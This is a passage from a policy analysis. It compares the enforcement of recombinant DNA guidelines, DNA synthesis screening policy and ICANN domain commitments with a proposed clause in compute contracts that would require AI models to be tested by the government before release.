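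In the meantime, the people who had to follow the rules weren't sure which ones applied. Epstein and colleagues treat the order as rescinding the framework outright, while the health department said on its page only that agencies would revise or replace it. The framework had itself superseded the department's 2023 guidance without formally cancelling it, and researchers disagreed about whether that guidance still applied. A compute contract could avoid this confusion with one sentence confirming that the voluntary memorandum continues if the testing clause ends.

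#### What suppliers did in the meantime

The suppliers' own consortium had already updated its protocol in September 2024 to fit the framework. That protocol didn't depend on the President, and it was stricter than the framework in places, such as having members keep screening records for eight years instead of the required three. Outside organisations also built the checks that the government hadn't. Beal and Alexanian report in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* that by October 2025 two non-profit bodies, IBBIS and SecureDNA, were offering suppliers blind pass-or-fail tests of their screening.

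Some in the field asked for a stricter condition. In June 2025, Mackelprang proposed in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* that grant terms should limit scientists to suppliers that had passed an outside assessment. A year later, leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for a law to require screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed, though an AI company gives up very little by supporting regulation of another industry.

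So suppliers seem to have kept cooperating willingly after the condition ended, whereas the Haifa parents did not go back to arriving on time. But this is a weak test of crowding out. The condition had barely begun, and suppliers knew that a replacement was coming, so they had good commercial reasons to keep their screening in order. It is also unclear from the public evidence how many small suppliers quietly cut back.

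#### The stricter version

The new policy came out on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, describes a move from suppliers vouching for themselves to NIST verifying the screeners and the health department publishing a list of approved suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also invokes the False Claims Act.

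The condition is now much firmer on paper. In practice, much depends on NIST, which has to write the standards and test the screeners, but only "subject to the availability of funding". The US AI testing institute is also part of NIST, so the DNA work is worth watching for anyone who wants to give that institute more models.

#### Private buyers and suppliers

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, so a supplier can skip screening and still sell to them. Suppose a supplier makes $1 million a year in profit and screening would cost it $300,000 (invented figures). If more than 30% of its profit comes from federally funded buyers, losing them would cost more than screening, so it screens. If only 10% comes from them, refusing to screen would cost it $100,000, and it has no financial reason to comply.

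A supplier that screens orders may well screen every customer, since it has already paid for the software and sorting customers by funding source is a nuisance. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes companies will do this, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. But the cost of human review still rises with the number of suspicious orders, which weakens the incentive to screen everyone.

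The condition also influences suppliers in other countries. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) estimates that American buyers make up 30% to 40% of the world market, and large Chinese suppliers, including BGI, have joined the consortium and attest that they screen. The paper also found that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened, while smaller ones were inconsistent. In November 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) still listed screening by more than 80% of suppliers as a goal for 2030.

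Large suppliers did not screen less in response to the gap, although the signalling argument might predict that they would. Several asked Congress to bind their competitors, which makes sense because a company that pays for screening loses sales to one that doesn't. Careful AI developers are in a similar position when a rival launches without waiting for a test, and they might react to a testing clause by asking for a law.

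### Promises about internet domains

ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's naming system, decides who may run a top-level domain such as .music. When it invited applications for new ones in 2012, companies made various promises about how they would run them. Governments worried that companies would forget these promises once they had their domains. According to ICANN, the governments' advisory committee asked that every commitment in an application be "transformed into binding contract obligation". In February 2013 ICANN published a draft contract with a section for "public interest commitments", some compulsory and others for the applicant to write.

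This is the closest case here to turning an AI company's own testing promise into a contract term. A former policy director at the organisation behind .org complains in *The Sad Story of Private Public Interest Commitments (PICs)* (CircleID, 2020) that the commitments never went through ICANN's usual process, in which businesses, governments and internet users make policy together. The rulebook that applicants relied on hadn't mentioned the commitments.

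#### How a complaint works

ICANN (2014) planned to enforce the commitments through random audits, news monitoring, and complaints from any person or organisation. According to ICANN's *About Public Interest Commitments Dispute Resolution Procedure (PICDRP)*, ICANN checks that a complaint is complete and names a commitment, then sends it to the company. If the complainant doesn't think the company has fixed the problem within 30 days, ICANN may send the case to a panel of experts. The standard wording in Law Insider's *Common use of PUBLIC INTEREST COMMITMENTS Clause in Contracts* requires the company to accept any reasonable remedy ICANN then imposes, up to and including the loss of its contract.

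At least one panel has found a breach, deciding in 2017 that the company running .feedback had not kept its commitment to operate transparently under clear, published policies. ICANN gave the company formal notice of the breach but did not take the domain away. That seems proportionate, and it shows how rarely anyone will want to use the largest penalty, since closing a top-level domain would hurt every customer with an address there.

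The contracts clearly made these promises harder to break, because they added a complaints procedure that a promise in an application lacks. Their effect on goodwill is less clear. Applicants made the promises partly to satisfy governments that could object to their bids, so public spirit was never their only motive. Similarly, in 2020 the private equity firm Ethos Capital offered binding commitments on prices and free expression to win approval for its purchase of the .org registry, but ICANN refused to approve the sale.

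Country-code domains such as .uk are mostly not covered by these contracts and set their own policies. By 2013 they had done so for decades, so what they did afterward is weak evidence of how a new condition affects outsiders.

#### Whether ICANN should be the judge

The more serious problem concerned ICANN's authority, because some commitments covered what people publish. Domain Incite's *ICANN content policing power grab may be dead* recounts that the company behind .sucks agreed to ban cyberbullying and .music agreed to ban piracy. To enforce the cyberbullying ban, ICANN may have to decide whether a website is bullying someone, which goes far beyond its job of keeping domain names working.

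In 2016, when the US government gave up its oversight role, ICANN adopted bylaws that define its mission more tightly. The bylaws protected existing contracts but left new ones open to challenge. ICANN's *Consultation Topic 2* explains that the board was reluctant to let companies add commitments about content if someone could later argue that enforcing them exceeded ICANN's mission. In June 2024 the board decided to keep such commitments out of the contracts for the next round of domains, so a company that wanted to make them would have to find another enforcer.

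Governments and companies had both accepted the idea of binding promises, and the contracts had clear penalties, but no enforcer had settled authority over the subject. An American testing clause could have a similar problem if one department signed it and another did the testing. A statute giving either department clear authority over such clauses would help more than another penalty.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

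The table sets the three cases beside a testing clause in a compute contract.

| | Recombinant DNA | DNA orders | Internet domains | AI testing clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need for the benefit | High: universities rely on grants | High for suppliers with many federally funded customers | Total: no contract, no domain | High for startups; low for most large developers |
| Seeing a breach | Hard without an insider | Fairly easy: testers can place trial orders | Often easy: policies and websites are public | Release is public, but access dates usually aren't |
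| Law behind the condition | No federal law on this research; some local rules | Controls on some sequences; fraud law; bills in Congress | Contract only | Disclosure laws; none requires a government test |
| Speed of change | Fast, but the rules grew lighter | Fast | Slow | Very fast |

#### Needing the benefit

Some of these conditions were firmer than others, largely because the organizations bound by them depended more on whoever set them. A university can't easily replace its federal grants, and only ICANN can give a company a place in the internet's directory of top-level domains. Most large AI developers depend on the state far less, so these cases are a poor guide to how those developers would behave, though a better one for startups and universities that need public computer time.

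The DNA policy puts the duty on buyers, and a government could do the same for AI by telling its departments and grant recipients to buy AI services only from developers that submit their models for testing. This would be a purchasing rule, not a compute contract, but it would reach companies that never ask for public land or chips. As with DNA suppliers, its strength would depend on how much of a developer's income came from those buyers.

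NIH's rule that one grant subjects all of an institution's recombinant DNA research to its safety guidelines is harder to copy. Universities have worked under it for decades, but it governs laboratory safety. A compute clause covering all of a developer's work could run into the free-speech limits from the HIV funding case, and a large developer would decline the compute.

#### Seeing a breach

Anyone with a modest budget and a plausible laboratory address can check a DNA supplier by sending it a trial order. Under the new policy, NIST will do this officially. AI testing has no equivalent. An outsider can examine a model after its release and find that its safeguards are poor, but must rely on the developer or the institute to learn whether the institute had the model 25 working days before release.

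ICANN's open complaints procedure would be worth copying if those dates were public. It lets an outsider start a case that the enforcer might prefer to ignore, which would help when a government has its own reasons to overlook a missed test. But the 30 days ICANN allows for talks would be much too long.

Publishing which companies comply can help criminals. Monrad and colleagues want criminals to stay unsure which DNA suppliers might let an order through, and a complete list of suppliers that don't screen would show them where to order. A register of untested AI models poses less of this risk, because a criminal can already try several models in an afternoon.

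#### Having a law behind it

In both biological cases, companies the condition didn't cover knew that a law might follow, which probably did much to keep them cooperative. This makes the cases less reassuring for AI in the United States, where the June 2026 order disclaims mandatory licensing of new models. Developers who think a law is unlikely have one less reason to match what a testing clause requires. The EU's rules give developers somewhat more reason to match it.

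The biological cases also differ on whether a condition makes a law more or less likely. NIH's guidelines helped prevent legislation, while support for legislation grew alongside the DNA framework, with bills introduced in both houses of Congress. Fears about recombinant DNA had eased by the time NIH relaxed its rules, but fears about synthetic DNA have grown, partly because of AI. Testing clauses seem more likely to follow the pattern of the DNA framework.

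The DNA condition and Biden's testing term for federal land both began under executive orders, and a new President undid them within months of taking office. The DNA condition came back because both parties wanted it and an industry was asking for it. No comparable support has revived the testing term.

#### Keeping up with the technology

The health department took 13 years to revise its 2010 guidance on DNA orders. Meanwhile, shorter pieces of DNA became more useful, and machines that print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory became a concern. AI has since made screening harder. In October 2025 a team including Microsoft researchers showed that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that some screening tools missed them. The team also helped develop a patch, which caught all but 3% in a second attempt.

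The new DNA policy calls for a review at least every four years, and NTI wants Congress to require one every two years. Either interval would be far too long for AI testing, since several generations of models could be released between reviews. But the policy's division of labour does carry over, with fixed duties for buyers and suppliers while NIST maintains the list of dangerous sequences and the method for finding them. The fixed duty and revisable schedule suggested earlier for a compute contract would work the same way.
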